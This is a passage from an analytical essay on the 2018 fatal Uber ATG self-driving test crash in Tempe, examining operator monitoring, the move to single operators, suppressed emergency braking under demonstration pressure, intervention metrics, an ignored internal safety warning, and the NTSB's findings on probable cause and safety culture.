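The rate of phone use is unknown because nobody knows how many videos the managers watched. The true number of offenders was very probably higher than 18, since managers mostly looked at people whom someone had already reported. Still, ATG knew before the crash that the problem was recurring. After catching 18 people with occasional checks, it had good reason to check more often, particularly as it had just started sending operators out alone.

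Operators knew about the rule. ATG covered it in training, and a poster next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe stated that phones were not allowed in the left seat. The NTSB criticised ATG for putting the rule in a general policy booklet, which meant operators never signed it separately. But Vasquez had signed a statement that she had read the company's driving policies and would follow them. A separate signature would probably have made much less difference than a real chance of getting caught.

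Investigators found no sign that anyone at ATG had reviewed a video of Vasquez. No colleague had reported her, and she earned her bonus in the quarter she began working alone. ATG awarded it for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which managers could judge without checking whether she watched the road. The NTSB's measurements cover only her last drive, so her earlier behaviour is unknown. If she was as inattentive on earlier drives, a supervisor could have spotted the problem in a few minutes of video.

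Regular reviews could also have been used for coaching, as the NTSB suggested, since even conscientious operators struggle to stay attentive. The reviews could have shown whether operators kept their hands above the wheel, as ATG required. A supervisor who sees an operator doing this less often can change the length of a shift or talk to the operator before anyone breaks a serious rule.

### Little warning from the car

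Reviews after a shift can't help in an emergency, when a distracted operator needs an alarm. ATG's software gave an alarm only after a one-second period of action suppression had ended. That period was partly meant to let the operator take control, but without an alarm at the start, it could help only an operator who had already seen the hazard.

When ATG switched off Volvo's system, it also removed the collision warning, which sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact in Volvo's simulation. If Vasquez had responded to a warning as fast as she responded to the sight of Herzberg, she would have started to act about 1.5 seconds before the impact, when hard braking could still have stopped the car. This estimate is optimistic, because she would first have had to look up and understand the alarm, and on the night of the crash she steered before she braked. But the warning was designed for drivers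 who are not looking, and the operators' job made inattention likely.

The software depended on an attentive operator, but ATG had removed the co-pilot who helped keep that operator attentive. At the time of the crash, ATG had replaced the co-pilot only with the tablet. The NTSB considered the decision to use one operator "even more significant" because ATG had already weakened other layers of safety.

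### How much a second operator would have added

If two monitors each look away 34% of the time, at unrelated times, both would be looking away about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). Adding the second person would therefore cut the unwatched time by nearly two-thirds.

The calculation assumes that the two people look away independently, which people in the same car don't do. They are likely to relax on the same quiet streets, they get tired at the same time of night, and they may distract each other by talking. If *p* is the share of time each looks away and *r* is the correlation between them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always look away together), both look away for *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*) of the time. The table applies this formula to a few invented cases.

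| Case | Each looks away | Nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 34% | 34% |
| Two, independent | 34% | 12% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 34% | 23% |
| Two, always at the same moments | 34% | 34% |
| Two, independent, each relying on the other | 50% | 25% |
| Two, independent, each keeping the other alert | 10% | 1% |

These figures describe single moments. An operator would need a longer lapse to miss a pedestrian who is in view for several seconds, and most of Vasquez's glances in the last three minutes were shorter than three seconds. Comparing the cases still shows how much the result depends on how two people affect each other.

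Psychologists have studied the fifth case, in which each person relies on the other, in the laboratory. They call the effect social loafing, meaning that people put less effort into a shared task when they think the result depends less on them. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Besides doing two other tasks, the participants supervised an automated system that made 144 diagnoses, and could check each one by opening two raw readings. Half worked alone. The others believed a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and only the team's result would count.

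People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner each checked an average of 85. At least one partner in each pair checked an average of 125, which was not significantly better than one person alone. People with a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

As a rough estimate from the averages, two people working independently who each checked 112 diagnoses would together have covered about 137. If each had checked 85, they would have covered about 120, which is close to what the pairs achieved. So the pairs seem to have lost their advantage because each person made less effort, rather than because both skipped the same diagnoses. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest real gain from working in pairs.

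The same loss of effort can occur when the partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people who inspected products for defects found fewer of them when they believed a robot had worked on the same products than when they worked alone, even in a session of about 90 minutes. One of the researchers told Robohub that the loss of motivation would tend to be much greater in longer shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback, conditions much like those of an evening on the Tempe loop. The researchers also cautioned that laboratory subjects know someone is watching them, which ATG's operators had less reason to believe.

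Even so, a second operator can make a crew more reliable. Cymek and colleagues describe a theoretical calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, and only larger crews do worse. ATG's two operators also had different jobs, so neither could simply leave the work to the other. And they could see each other, unlike the participants in the chemical plant experiment, who sat behind dividing walls.

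Individual feedback appears to make the biggest difference. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and again the pairs did no better than one person. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. For ATG, this would have meant keeping two operators in the car and regularly reviewing the video of each.

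By sending operators out alone, ATG also made it less likely that anyone would check the camera footage. Managers usually looked at a video only after someone had reported an operator, and the colleague in the passenger seat had been best placed to do that.

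## What pressure was the programme under to show progress?

In the autumn of 2017, ATG's managers were trying to convince a new chief executive that self-driving cars were worth the money. During the same months, ATG began sending operators out alone, and in November its engineers restricted what the software could do in an emergency. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions schedule pressure, so this part of the account relies on documents and interviews that the New York Times, BuzzFeed News and Business Insider obtained.

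### Deadlines and the chief executive's ride

Uber had a commercial reason to hurry. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until 2017, called self-driving cars an existential threat to the business, because a rival that paid no drivers could offer cheaper rides. Anand's BuzzFeed News article *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* (2017) reports that ATG had already set itself one deadline it could not meet. In the autumn of 2016 Anthony Levandowski, who then led the division, wanted cars running in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Engineers objected that this was too aggressive and got the target changed. In December Uber instead started a trial with two people in every car, but the software was not ready, and one of the cars ran a red light on the first day.

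Levandowski left in the spring of 2017, and Eric Meyhofer took over. A few months later Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick. Khosrowshahi considered closing the division but came to see it as important to Uber's long-term prospects, according to a New York Times passage quoted by Boing Boing (2018). It is unclear when ATG's managers learned that his view had changed. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees, read internal emails and meeting notes, and found that the managers feared he would cancel the project. They had a lot to lose, since ATG was spending between $600 million and $1 billion a year and paying senior engineers over $400,000 and directors around $1 million, according to insiders.

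The managers planned to take Khosrowshahi for a ride in about April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018), citing the Times report, notes that Uber also intended to open a self-driving car service in Arizona by December. Staff talked about "Dara's ride", and Meyhofer liked to say that ATG needed to "sizzle". The Arizona team saw the visit as a critical opportunity and wanted to complete the ride without human intervention. Khosrowshahi cancelled the trip after the crash. Uber said the two were unrelated, but Business Insider reported that the crash was the reason.

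ATG's deadlines were a problem because its software was so far from ready. Many safe programmes have deadlines, and a demonstration is a normal way for a chief executive to judge an expensive project.

### How far behind the cars were

Five days after the crash, Wakabayashi reported in the New York Times article *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that ATG was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. The article drew on 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed people who knew the Phoenix operation. The cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles such as big rigs. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had averaged nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California the year before.

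Some outlets that repeated the story presented the target as the cars' actual performance. Cheddar, for example, reported that Uber's cars could go just 13 miles before a human had to step in. The true figure was probably lower, since ATG was struggling to reach 13 miles.

The table combines these numbers with figures from Anand, from the news site Techwire and from Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group.

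| Cars and roads | Period | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Scottsdale Road, Arizona | One week in March 2017 | 0.67 |
| Uber, Arizona State University loop | The same week | 1.3 |
| Uber, California | November 2017 to March 2018 | 0.35 |
| Uber, Arizona | March 2018 | Target of 13 |
| Cruise, California | 2017 | 1,254 |
| Waymo, California | 2017 | 5,596 |

Uber's target in Arizona was 37 times the figure it recorded in California over the same winter. California's streets may have been harder to drive on, but a gap that large suggests Uber was also counting differently in the two states.

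Waymo and Uber certainly counted differently. Uber told BuzzFeed News that its interventions could include the software handing back control and the car returning control towards the end of a trip. Waymo's report to California for the year to November 2016 listed 124 disengagements, the state's word for interventions, and the company wrote that it had left out many thousands of routine ones. Inverse gives the distance as 635,868 miles, which works out at one disengagement every 5,128 miles, about 400 times better than Uber's later target. If Waymo had included, say, 5,000 routine disengagements, its rate would have been one every 124 miles, still almost ten times better than that target.

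The intervention rate also depends on the roads. Fortune (2017) noted that Uber had driven many of its miles in urban Pittsburgh. According to The Robot Report, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt said that a minute of testing in San Francisco was worth about an hour in the suburbs, where Waymo did most of its testing. A high rate can also mean that operators are careful. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US transport department on automation, told Anand that Uber's operators seemed to intervene regularly out of caution. He added that a company would want far better numbers than these before removing the operators.

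As a rough estimate, if interventions came at random at the target rate of one every 13 miles, a car would complete the 11.2-mile Tempe loop without one about 42% of the time (e^(−11.2/13)). For a 90% chance, it would have to average 106 miles between interventions, about eight times the target. The managers could have chosen a shorter or easier route for Khosrowshahi, and would surely have rehearsed it. Even so, they had good reason to look for quick ways to make the car appear more capable.

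### Two messages in November 2017

In November 2017 Eric Hanson, of ATG's product team, sent engineers a document setting out requirements for the year-end demonstration. According to Business Insider, whose reporters saw an email describing the document, its requirements included "rider-experience metrics" and a limit of one "bad experience" per ride. ATG used that term when a car braked too hard, jerked forcefully or otherwise did something that might startle a passenger. In the March 2017 figures that Anand obtained, bad experiences happened about every 2 miles on Scottsdale Road and every 7 miles on the university loop. A ride of 11.2 miles would have stayed within the limit only about half the time, even at the better rate.

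Hard braking counted as a bad experience under this definition, even though a car needs to brake hard when someone steps into the road. Engineers told Business Insider that they could easily tune the car to drive more smoothly, but that with such immature software this meant making it ignore some of what it detected, whether real or not. Some people who had been working on safety problems were aghast.

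Two days after the document went out, several ATG engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. The action suppression that held back the brakes in Tempe probably began with this change, although the NTSB gives no date for that rule and does not mention the email. The engineers said an emergency manoeuvre could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not attentive, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". Within weeks they had partly restored hard swerving, but hard braking stayed off.

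The email's reasoning is coherent and fits the worry about false alarms that ATG later described to the NTSB. Templeton (2018), in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, offers a charitable reading in which a system that brakes hard at every bridge is unusable on the road, so engineers who leave it off have not really disabled a safeguard. Templeton was still waiting for confirmation, but thought the leaks suggested that ATG had a workable system and turned it down.

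Business Insider's sources suspected that the decision was at least partly meant to please Khosrowshahi. One employee said that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. That is true, but it is little evidence of why the engineers made the change. Business Insider printed no direct reply from Uber on this point. An Uber spokesperson said in general terms that the company had reviewed its safety procedures and made many changes, and denied some details, such as a claim that the cars stopped for the shadows of tree branches.

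The two-day gap looks suspicious, but it left engineers little time to absorb a new comfort goal, redesign the emergency rules and agree on the result. They may have begun before the document arrived, perhaps knowing that it was coming, or the two teams may have acted separately. An engineer who worked closely with Meyhofer described a division in which one team would not know that another had disabled a feature. Business Insider ties the limit of one bad experience to the demonstration at the end of the year, so Templeton's essay is wrong to assume that it applied to Khosrowshahi's ride.

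ATG also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that November, so a smoother ride benefited almost nobody on an ordinary test drive. Engineers who cared only about comfort could have restricted the brakes just for demonstrations. This slightly favours the safety explanation. But neither motive explains why the system gave no alert when action suppression began. A sound would not have jolted anyone, and Templeton found it hard to think of a reason for leaving out an alert. Haste or poor coordination seems a more likely cause.

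### Bonuses and "perverse incentives"

According to International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, ATG measured its progress partly by the miles driven between interventions of any kind, between "critical" ones that prevented likely harm, and between bad experiences.

Several people told Business Insider that Uber also paid some employees bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. One former engineer blamed the bonus structure for all of the division's bad behaviour. Uber acknowledged the bonuses but said that only a few people had received them and that it had recently ended them. How much the bonuses mattered depends on who received them, since a bonus for a senior manager can affect everyone who works to that manager's deadlines.

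Uber acknowledged in its November 2018 safety report that some of its earlier measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". When managers concentrate on how far a car drives without help, operators may feel pressure not to take control even when they should. If operators take control 130 times in 1,300 miles, they average 10 miles between interventions. If they let 30 of the milder cases pass, the average rises to 13 miles, and the division meets its target without improving its software.

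Restricting emergency braking could have improved the weekly figures in a similar way. Each false alarm that no longer made the car brake hard meant one fewer bad experience and perhaps one fewer intervention. The engineers may not have intended this, but managers reading the figures would have seen progress.

The problem extended beyond Uber. The NTSB cites critics of California's reporting rule who feared that a developer might reduce its disengagement count by letting the software stay in control closer to the limit of safety. Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, complained in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) that companies defined disengagements so narrowly that thousands of safety-related ones were left out of the counts, and that companies that reported honestly looked worse. Even Waymo (2019), which had the most to gain from the comparison, argued for looking at much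 more than disengagements.

ATG seems to have had doubts about how it measured safety before the crash. In 2017 it asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for help with a framework for measuring safety, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018). In its 2018 report, Uber cited RAND's work and accepted that it would need better measures, but did not fully develop any.

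### Why the mileage could not show that the cars were safe

Total mileage was an even weaker guide to safety. In early 2017 Uber's fleet was covering more than 20,000 miles a week, and by March 2018 it had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles on a single route.

Driving 560,000 miles is very little compared with how rarely people die on the road. In Senate testimony, the NTSB put US road deaths in 2018 at 36,560. Americans drove about 3.24 trillion miles that year, so the rate was about 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be an average of 0.006 deaths over that distance.

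A fleet as deadly as ordinary traffic would therefore have a 99.4% chance of covering the distance without killing anyone. The chance would be 94% for a fleet ten times as deadly and 53% for one a hundred times as deadly. ATG would have needed to drive about 265 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no deadlier than ordinary traffic. At 20,000 miles a week, that would have taken about 250 years.

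A single death is much more informative. If ATG's cars had been as safe as ordinary traffic, the chance of a death within 560,000 miles would have been about 1 in 160. This figure overstates the evidence against them because it counts only miles on the route where the crash happened. But even over ten times the distance, the chance would have been about 6%. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, since it mixes highways with city streets and sober drivers with drunk ones.

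Uber's truck division, Otto, had relied on far less test driving. In October 2016 it sent a truck 120 miles along a Colorado highway with the driver in the sleeping compartment. Before that trip, Otto had completed five consecutive test runs, totalling 625 miles, without an intervention. Steven Shladover, who chaired a national research committee on vehicle automation, told Anand that the testing showed nothing about whether the system was safe.

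### What would show that pressure caused the design choices

There is good evidence that ATG was under pressure. The Times and Business Insider drew on documents as well as interviews, and Uber admitted that some of its measures had created bad incentives. The product document also shows that plans for a demonstration affected what managers asked of engineers. The evidence that those requests led to the rules that held back the brakes is weaker.

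The NTSB's findings neither support that step nor rule it out. In a concurring statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, offered a different explanation. He thought ATG had dropped the second operator because the car was performing as well as expected or better, and he called this automation complacency. That is hard to reconcile with a division struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention. Still, managers can be both hurried and overconfident, and the cars may have looked better on a familiar loop than in the figures for all of Arizona.

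To settle the matter, investigators would need the engineers' discussions from the weeks before the email. If the engineers were debating false alarms before the product team set its limit, the limit did not start the change but may have sped it up. Data on how often the cars braked unnecessarily that autumn would show how serious the safety problem was. It would also help to know which alternatives the engineers considered, such as an alert for the operator, lower speeds, or keeping the cars off public roads until the braking worked. A record of managers rejecting one of these because of the demonstrations would come close to proof.

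ATG's later behaviour doesn't settle the question either. By December 2018 it had removed action suppression, and it told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This doesn't show that the rule had been unnecessary, because the software was a year newer and the cars now drove no faster than 25 mph. The pressure had also continued. According to documents seen by Business Insider, the message at a September 2018 meeting of Meyhofer's senior leaders was still that ATG had to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

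## Who gave warning inside Uber, and why did testing go on?

Before the crash, several people at ATG objected to how it ran its tests. The best-documented objection is an email that Robbie Miller, an Uber manager, sent to ATG's leaders on 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg died.

### Miller's email

The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public nine months later. Miller had sent it to Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. He told them that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the software had performed badly. He said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He thought that several operators lacked proper vetting or training, and that ATG rarely fired people who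 repeatedly drove badly.

Miller also described two incidents that he said ATG was slow to deal with. In Pittsburgh, a test car drove onto a sidewalk, and managers "essentially ignored" this for days until he raised it, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. In late 2017, another test car nearly collided with a vehicle, and the investigation took two weeks. Miller, who had previously worked at Waymo, wrote that Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks if one of its cars had driven onto a sidewalk.

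Miller wanted ATG to put a second operator back in each car and to let junior employees halt testing if they saw a safety problem. He also thought ATG could cut its fleet by 85% without slowing development, because the cars were collecting more data than the engineers needed (The Verge, *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision*, 2018).

None of the seven recipients replied, though Miller's superior told him that the team would look into the matter, according to Gizmodo. Miller left for another job three days after sending the email. Uber later said that its safety review after the crash had covered his concerns. Its public statement did not address his claims individually.

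The Information says Miller worked in the testing-operations group, while Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) says he worked in Uber's self-driving truck division. If Wired is right, he was criticising a fleet he did not run, and may have known some of what he described only second-hand. But The Information checked his claims with 15 former and five current employees, and because he was about to leave, he had little reason to soften his criticism.

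### His figures and Uber's own list

Miller's numbers look hard to reconcile with the list of 37 crashes and incidents that ATG gave the NTSB. That list covers September 2016 to March 2018, an average of about two incidents a month. Damage nearly every other day would mean 13 or 14 cases in February alone.

The table compares rates per million miles. Miller wrote in his email that the fleet collided with something every 15,000 miles. The rate for ATG's list assumes a total of about three million miles, based on the two million Uber announced in December 2017 plus twelve weeks at the 84,000 miles a week that Wired reports. The last two rows come from Miller's 2019 comparison, described in Streetsblog's *BRAKE TIME* (2019).

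| Source of the count | What it covers | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's email | Uber test cars "hitting things" | 67 |
| ATG's list | Contact with a test car under computer control | About 12 |
| Miller in 2019, prototypes across the industry | Crashes with property damage | 22.9 |
| Miller in 2019, human drivers | Crashes with property damage | 17.7 |

The first two rows almost certainly count different things. ATG's list includes only cars under computer control, and the test car hit something in just two of its 37 cases. Miller was complaining mainly about cars that hit things when their operator or software was at fault. So either most of his cases happened while a person was driving, or ATG's list was badly incomplete. The first seems likelier, since operators drove by hand in the garage and while mapping new streets, where they could easily scrape a car. But Miller also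 alleged that ATG failed to follow up incidents, so its records may have missed some.

In 25 of ATG's cases, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and Miller may have blamed some of these collisions on the software braking needlessly.

So ATG's list doesn't refute Miller, but his figures don't show that the software was hitting something every 15,000 miles. Even if much of the damage happened while operators were driving by hand, it still reflected badly on them, because they were supposed to correct the software's mistakes.

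His claim about near misses is more relevant to pedestrians. He put the rate as high as one every 100 miles, or 840 a week at 84,000 miles a week. The press accounts don't include his definition of a near miss, and many may have been trivial. But a division that needed two weeks to investigate one near-collision could not have properly investigated more than a small fraction of them. A fleet 85% smaller would have had about 126 a week.

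### Other warnings

A lead safety driver also emailed Meyhofer "a couple of days" before the crash, according to Business Insider. The email listed many grievances about how the operators were managed and their working conditions. Operators were complaining about long hours and about being told too little about what to test and watch for, but their main complaint was the change to one operator per car.

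This email and Miller's were probably separate. Business Insider describes the author as a driver and names only Meyhofer as a recipient, and the email seems to have been sent a few days after Miller's. Press accounts of Miller's email also hardly mention working conditions. But this isn't certain, because both emails concerned the operators, and Business Insider neither named the driver nor printed the text. Its article also appeared before Miller's email became public, so a source could have misremembered who wrote what.

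Engineers worried that ATG did too little testing in settings where a fault could not hurt anyone. One told Business Insider that its simulation, in which software drives through virtual traffic, was "almost nonexistent, utter garbage". On the test track, each project team worked in its own way and nobody oversaw the work as a whole.

Better testing of this kind might have exposed the fault that killed Herzberg. If engineers had moved one of the operators' training dummies and a bicycle across several lanes of the track, they could have seen that the software repeatedly lost the person's direction of travel. The engineers gave these accounts after the crash, but ATG had hired a respected simulation specialist in February 2018, which suggests that its managers had recognised the weakness in its testing by then.

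Some staff had doubts much earlier. At least 19 employees left ATG between August 2016 and March 2017, according to a Recode report summarised by Fortune (2017). Staff at the time worried about the ethics of deploying systems that ATG had not thoroughly tested, but were also unhappy with the leadership and the neglect of self-driving trucks. Jonathan Barentine, who ran operator training in Tempe, told Wired that all his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" when ATG began sending operators out alone. He said a solo operator would normally test only the more mature versions of the software.

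### Where a warning could go

ATG had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible for that as well as for running the tests. The NTSB also found that ATG lacked staff with a background in safety management. ATG had no formal safety plan, and no document setting out who was responsible for assessing risk. Uber maintained that its policies and engineering practices together amounted to a plan. Fortune (2019) reported that employees had a list of company values, such as "do the right thing".

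Under this arrangement, enforcing the safety rules was nobody's main job. ATG's policy required operators to take drug tests before starting work, at random, and after an accident, but Vasquez never took one. Neither her supervisor, who came to the scene straight after the crash, nor anyone else in management asked her to take one.

It also meant that people had to take safety concerns to the managers responsible for keeping the cars running. Operators could report software faults through the tablet and at the debriefing after each shift. Thomason and his team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week and ranked them at regular meetings. This process worked for faults that an engineer could fix, such as the car's trouble with tree branches, but it was a poor way to object that the fleet was too big or that one operator per car was not enough.

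ATG also encouraged operators to report themselves and each other for breaking its rules. That could catch someone using a phone, but it didn't help an operator who thought a manager's decision was unsafe. ATG's discipline may also have discouraged operators from reporting themselves. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, told Wired that he reported himself for taking a photo at a red light on his first day alone. Managers checked the video, which showed him still typing after the car had moved off, and dismissed him to set an example. The offence was serious, but other operators could conclude that it was safer to keep quiet.

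Anyone with a broader concern had to persuade their manager or write to Meyhofer, who was trying to show Uber's chief executive that the programme was making progress. Several people told Business Insider that Meyhofer got frustrated with people he saw as naysayers, though others described him as a well-meaning man in a job too difficult for him.

Complaints sometimes led to fixes. In December 2017, operators in Pittsburgh reported headaches from a new software release that made the cars brake hard and often. Ryan Kelley, one of the operators, told Business Insider that the manager responsible for safety accused them of faking the headaches, which Uber denies. The manager then went out in a car, felt the braking, and suspended the route until engineers had fixed the problem.

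That problem was easy to act on, because the manager could confirm it in a single ride and stopping one route caused little disruption. A single ride would not have shown him that lone operators were slowly losing concentration. Miller's main remedy would also have taken most of the fleet off the road, and the division measured its progress in miles. He told an interviewer in 2019 that companies find it hard to recall every vehicle and leave hundreds of operators sitting around for weeks. ATG had no formal safety plan, so it probably had no agreed list of events that would ground the fleet, and anyone who wanted it grounded had to win the argument each time.

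ATG dismissed Kelley about a month after the braking complaint. He believes it was because he had raised safety concerns, while Uber says that he let the car roll through a stop sign and failed to report it. Other employees told Business Insider that people who questioned decisions ended up on a "hit list". But in an internal survey in October 2018, 82% of ATG's staff said they felt able to report safety concerns without retaliation, 4% said they did not, and 14% were neutral.

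The survey is better evidence of what most employees thought that autumn than a handful of interviews, but it is little evidence of what they thought in March. By October, ATG had introduced safety reforms and laid off its entire Tempe workforce, including the operators who had driven there alone. Some employees suspected their managers of monitoring their messages, and they may not have trusted a company survey either. Also, 4% of 1,100 people is about 44, who might include those with the most serious concerns.

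ATG introduced "concern reporting" only after the crash. It lets any employee report an issue and ask for testing to stop. This resembles Miller's proposal, but someone else still decides whether testing stops. ATG also set up a separate safety department.

### Would heeding Miller have saved Herzberg?

Press reports, including *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), presented Miller's email as a missed chance to prevent the death. Whether the email could have prevented it depends on which of Miller's proposals ATG would have adopted, and how fast.

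Better vetting and training would have come too late, and might not have made a difference in Vasquez's case. She had passed every stage of the training, and her two speeding offences in the three years before ATG hired her were within its limits. None of the email's reported complaints concerned the emergency braking rules or the software's failure to anticipate jaywalkers.

The other proposals could have worked. If ATG had grounded 85% of its cars at random by that Sunday, this car would have had an 85% chance of staying in the garage. But a smaller fleet driving the same software for the same total distance would only have spread the danger over a longer period, unless the engineers used the time to improve the software. A second operator would have made the drive itself safer, and ATG had enough operators in Tempe to start putting two in each car immediately if it sent out fewer cars.

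ATG could have acted in time, as it showed by stopping all its road testing within a day of the crash. But Miller's email left only three full working days before the weekend, and a promise to look into a colleague's concerns is an ordinary response in that time. Even a conscientious manager might have spent the week checking Miller's figures. An immediate pause or a second operator would probably have saved Herzberg, but starting a review probably would not have.

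The timing also makes the email seem to show more foresight than it did. Suppose ATG's staff sent an average of one serious warning a month, at random times. There would be about a 15% chance of at least one in the five days before any given date (1 − e^(−5/30)). With an average of one a week, the chance rises to about 51%. These rates are invented, but a division with more than 1,000 people and hundreds of known software problems would often have had a recent warning.

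People also remember warnings that came true more than those that didn't. One software developer told Business Insider that his team had worried about the car killing a toddler in a parking lot, because it was poor at detecting objects within a couple of metres. If that had happened, his concern might now be the famous one. Kelley told CityLab (2018) that "we saw this coming", but he said this after the crash, when he was bitter about losing his job.

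Miller's email is better evidence than such recollections because he wrote it before the crash and made specific proposals, one of which would have restored a safeguard missing in Tempe. But the earlier objections to using one operator are more damaging to ATG. Employees raised them when ATG made that change in the autumn of 2017, which gave managers about five months to reconsider, while Miller sent his email in the last week before the crash.

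## Was the cause the operator or the organisation?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed three contributing failures at ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to ATG's inadequate safety culture. Finally, it cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

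Only two of the board's 19 findings concern the operator's inattention, while eleven concern ATG's technology, staffing and management. One of the eleven is that ATG's safety culture contributed to her distraction. So in the board's account the organisation's failures partly explain the operator's, and much of the later argument is about what it means to call one of these failures the cause.

### What "probable cause" means

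The NTSB's report does not define "probable cause". In *Death By Uber 4*, the human factors consultant Marc Green says he thinks the board follows an old convention in transport safety, under which the event closest to the crash is the probable cause and earlier ones are contributing factors. He traces the convention to Jerome Lederer, an early US aviation safety official. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, does something similar in its much-quoted statistic that human error is involved in 94% of crashes. According to Green, NHTSA explains in the fine print that the driver in those crashes had the last chance to avoid a collision, and that the figure doesn't assign cause or fault.

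The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, similarly called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*, an annotated reprint of Lauren Smiley's Wired article. If the probable cause is only the last link, readers can infer little about who was most at fault from the board's naming of the operator. But most people who read that a distracted operator was the probable cause won't know the convention and will take the finding as a verdict on who was to blame.

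Green also thinks the NTSB applied the convention inconsistently, because Herzberg kept walking into the car's path until the end and so should count as a probable cause too. He objects that the NTSB left the software out of its statement of cause. Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, adds that the NTSB did not examine the machine-learning algorithms that misclassified Herzberg or ask whether the training data had gaps.

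The complaint about the software is partly right. Two findings criticise its limitations and its braking rules, and the phrase "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" presumably covers them. But the statement of cause does not mention that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Appicharla is also right that the board never established why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

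### The pedestrian and the state

Herzberg's blood test showed methamphetamine at a level that, according to the NTSB, strongly indicated impairment. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, put it at about ten times the therapeutic dose. The board could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake, so it found only that her behaviour was "possibly" due to the drug. Its statement of cause omits that caution and calls her "the impaired pedestrian".

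Green thinks the pedestrian's behaviour was probably the major cause of her death. She could have waited as long as she liked for a gap, the car's headlights were easy to see, and a car's path is far more predictable than a pedestrian's. This is a fair account of what she could have done, but a poor defence of ATG, because people crossed there every day and the company trained its operators to expect them. A developer that tests on city streets has to plan for pedestrians who make mistakes, including those who have taken drugs.

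Arizona required almost nothing of companies testing self-driving cars. A 2015 executive order let them test without applying to the state, and ATG submitted no statement or application before or during its testing in Tempe. Nieman Storyboard recounts that California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016 because the company refused to get a testing permit, and that Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona the next day. A permit process might not have caught the problem with the braking rules, but it could at least have made ATG write down how it would keep a lone operator attentive.

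### Safety culture and the four parts of a safety management system

The NTSB's definition of safety culture resembles one that a British advisory committee on nuclear safety proposed in 1993. Both start from people's values and attitudes, which are hard to observe, so the board looked at how a company assesses risk, supervises its staff and checks that its rules work. A company that does these things systematically throughout the organisation has the framework of a safety management system (SMS), an idea the board takes from aviation.

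An SMS has four parts, and the board found a failure at ATG in each.

| Part of an SMS | Purpose | Failure at ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, processes and responsibilities | No corporate safety plan; drug testing required on paper but carried out only sporadically |
| Safety risk management | Decides which new controls the company needs and which to change | Too few layers of safety around unfinished software |
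| Safety assurance | Checks whether the controls work and looks for new risks | Cameras in the cars, but managers rarely reviewed the video |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates the rules | Phone and disciplinary rules inside a general booklet, which operators did not sign for individually |

The failures in the second and third rows are directly relevant to the crash, while those in the other two are mostly evidence about the company. For example, Vasquez never took any of the drug tests that ATG's policy required. The board nevertheless ruled out impairment as a factor, because a police officer trained to recognise drug use had examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test. The missing tests therefore did not cause the crash, but investigators had to rely on a roadside examination instead of a blood sample.

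ATG also had no policy for managing fatigue. Its only communication on the subject was in February 2018, when it told supervisors in a memo that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. The board found no sign that Vasquez was tired.

### The case for holding the operator responsible

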